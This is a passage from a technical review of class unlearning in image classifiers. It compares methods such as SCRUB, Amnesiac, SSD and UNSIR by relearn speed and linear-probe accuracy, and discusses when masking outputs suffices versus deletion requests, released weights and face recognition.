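The other two rows show that recovery speed can be misleading. SCRUB, which trains a network to disagree with the original on the forget set, recovered fastest, but only because it labelled nearly everything as the removed class. Testers should therefore record retain accuracy at the moment of recovery. Amnesiac never recovered, yet a linear probe on its features still found 74.7% of the class, more than after SSD. Ha and colleagues likewise warn that a class can stay clustered inside a network even when fine-tuning fails to bring it back.

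None of these studies included probes or similarity tests on Scissorhands, so relearn time is the main evidence about what the method leaves inside a classifier.

### Which uses need internal removal

Removing the class from the output is enough if users see only the network's answers and the owner only wants a label to stop appearing, for example because a shop no longer sells a product. Logit masking does this immediately without harming the other classes, so SSD would add risk for no benefit.

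For a deletion request, the unlearned model should also match a model retrained without the class on the internal tests. Some trace of the class can remain, since the class can also be found in the retrained model. Masking the class's output fails this standard because it leaves the original features unchanged.

Removing an ability from a network is harder when other people can download its weights. Retraining may not be enough, because Dehghani and colleagues recovered 39.6% of a CIFAR-100 class from retrained models using five images. The owner needs features that separate the class less well than a retrained model's do. Gao and colleagues tried to produce such features by tying each row of the final layer to its class's average features during unlearning. Combined with UNSIR on CIFAR-10, this lowered the probe's accuracy to 31.2%, against 77.4% for retraining, and kept 91.8% accuracy on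 the other classes. But the network itself still recognised 12.9% of the removed class, and it recognised 78.1% when the same change was combined with SalUn.

Many face recognition systems discard the final layer after training and match people by comparing the features of two photographs, which also works for people who were not in the training data. Masking a person's class therefore has no effect on such a system, and even retraining without their photographs may not stop it from recognising them.
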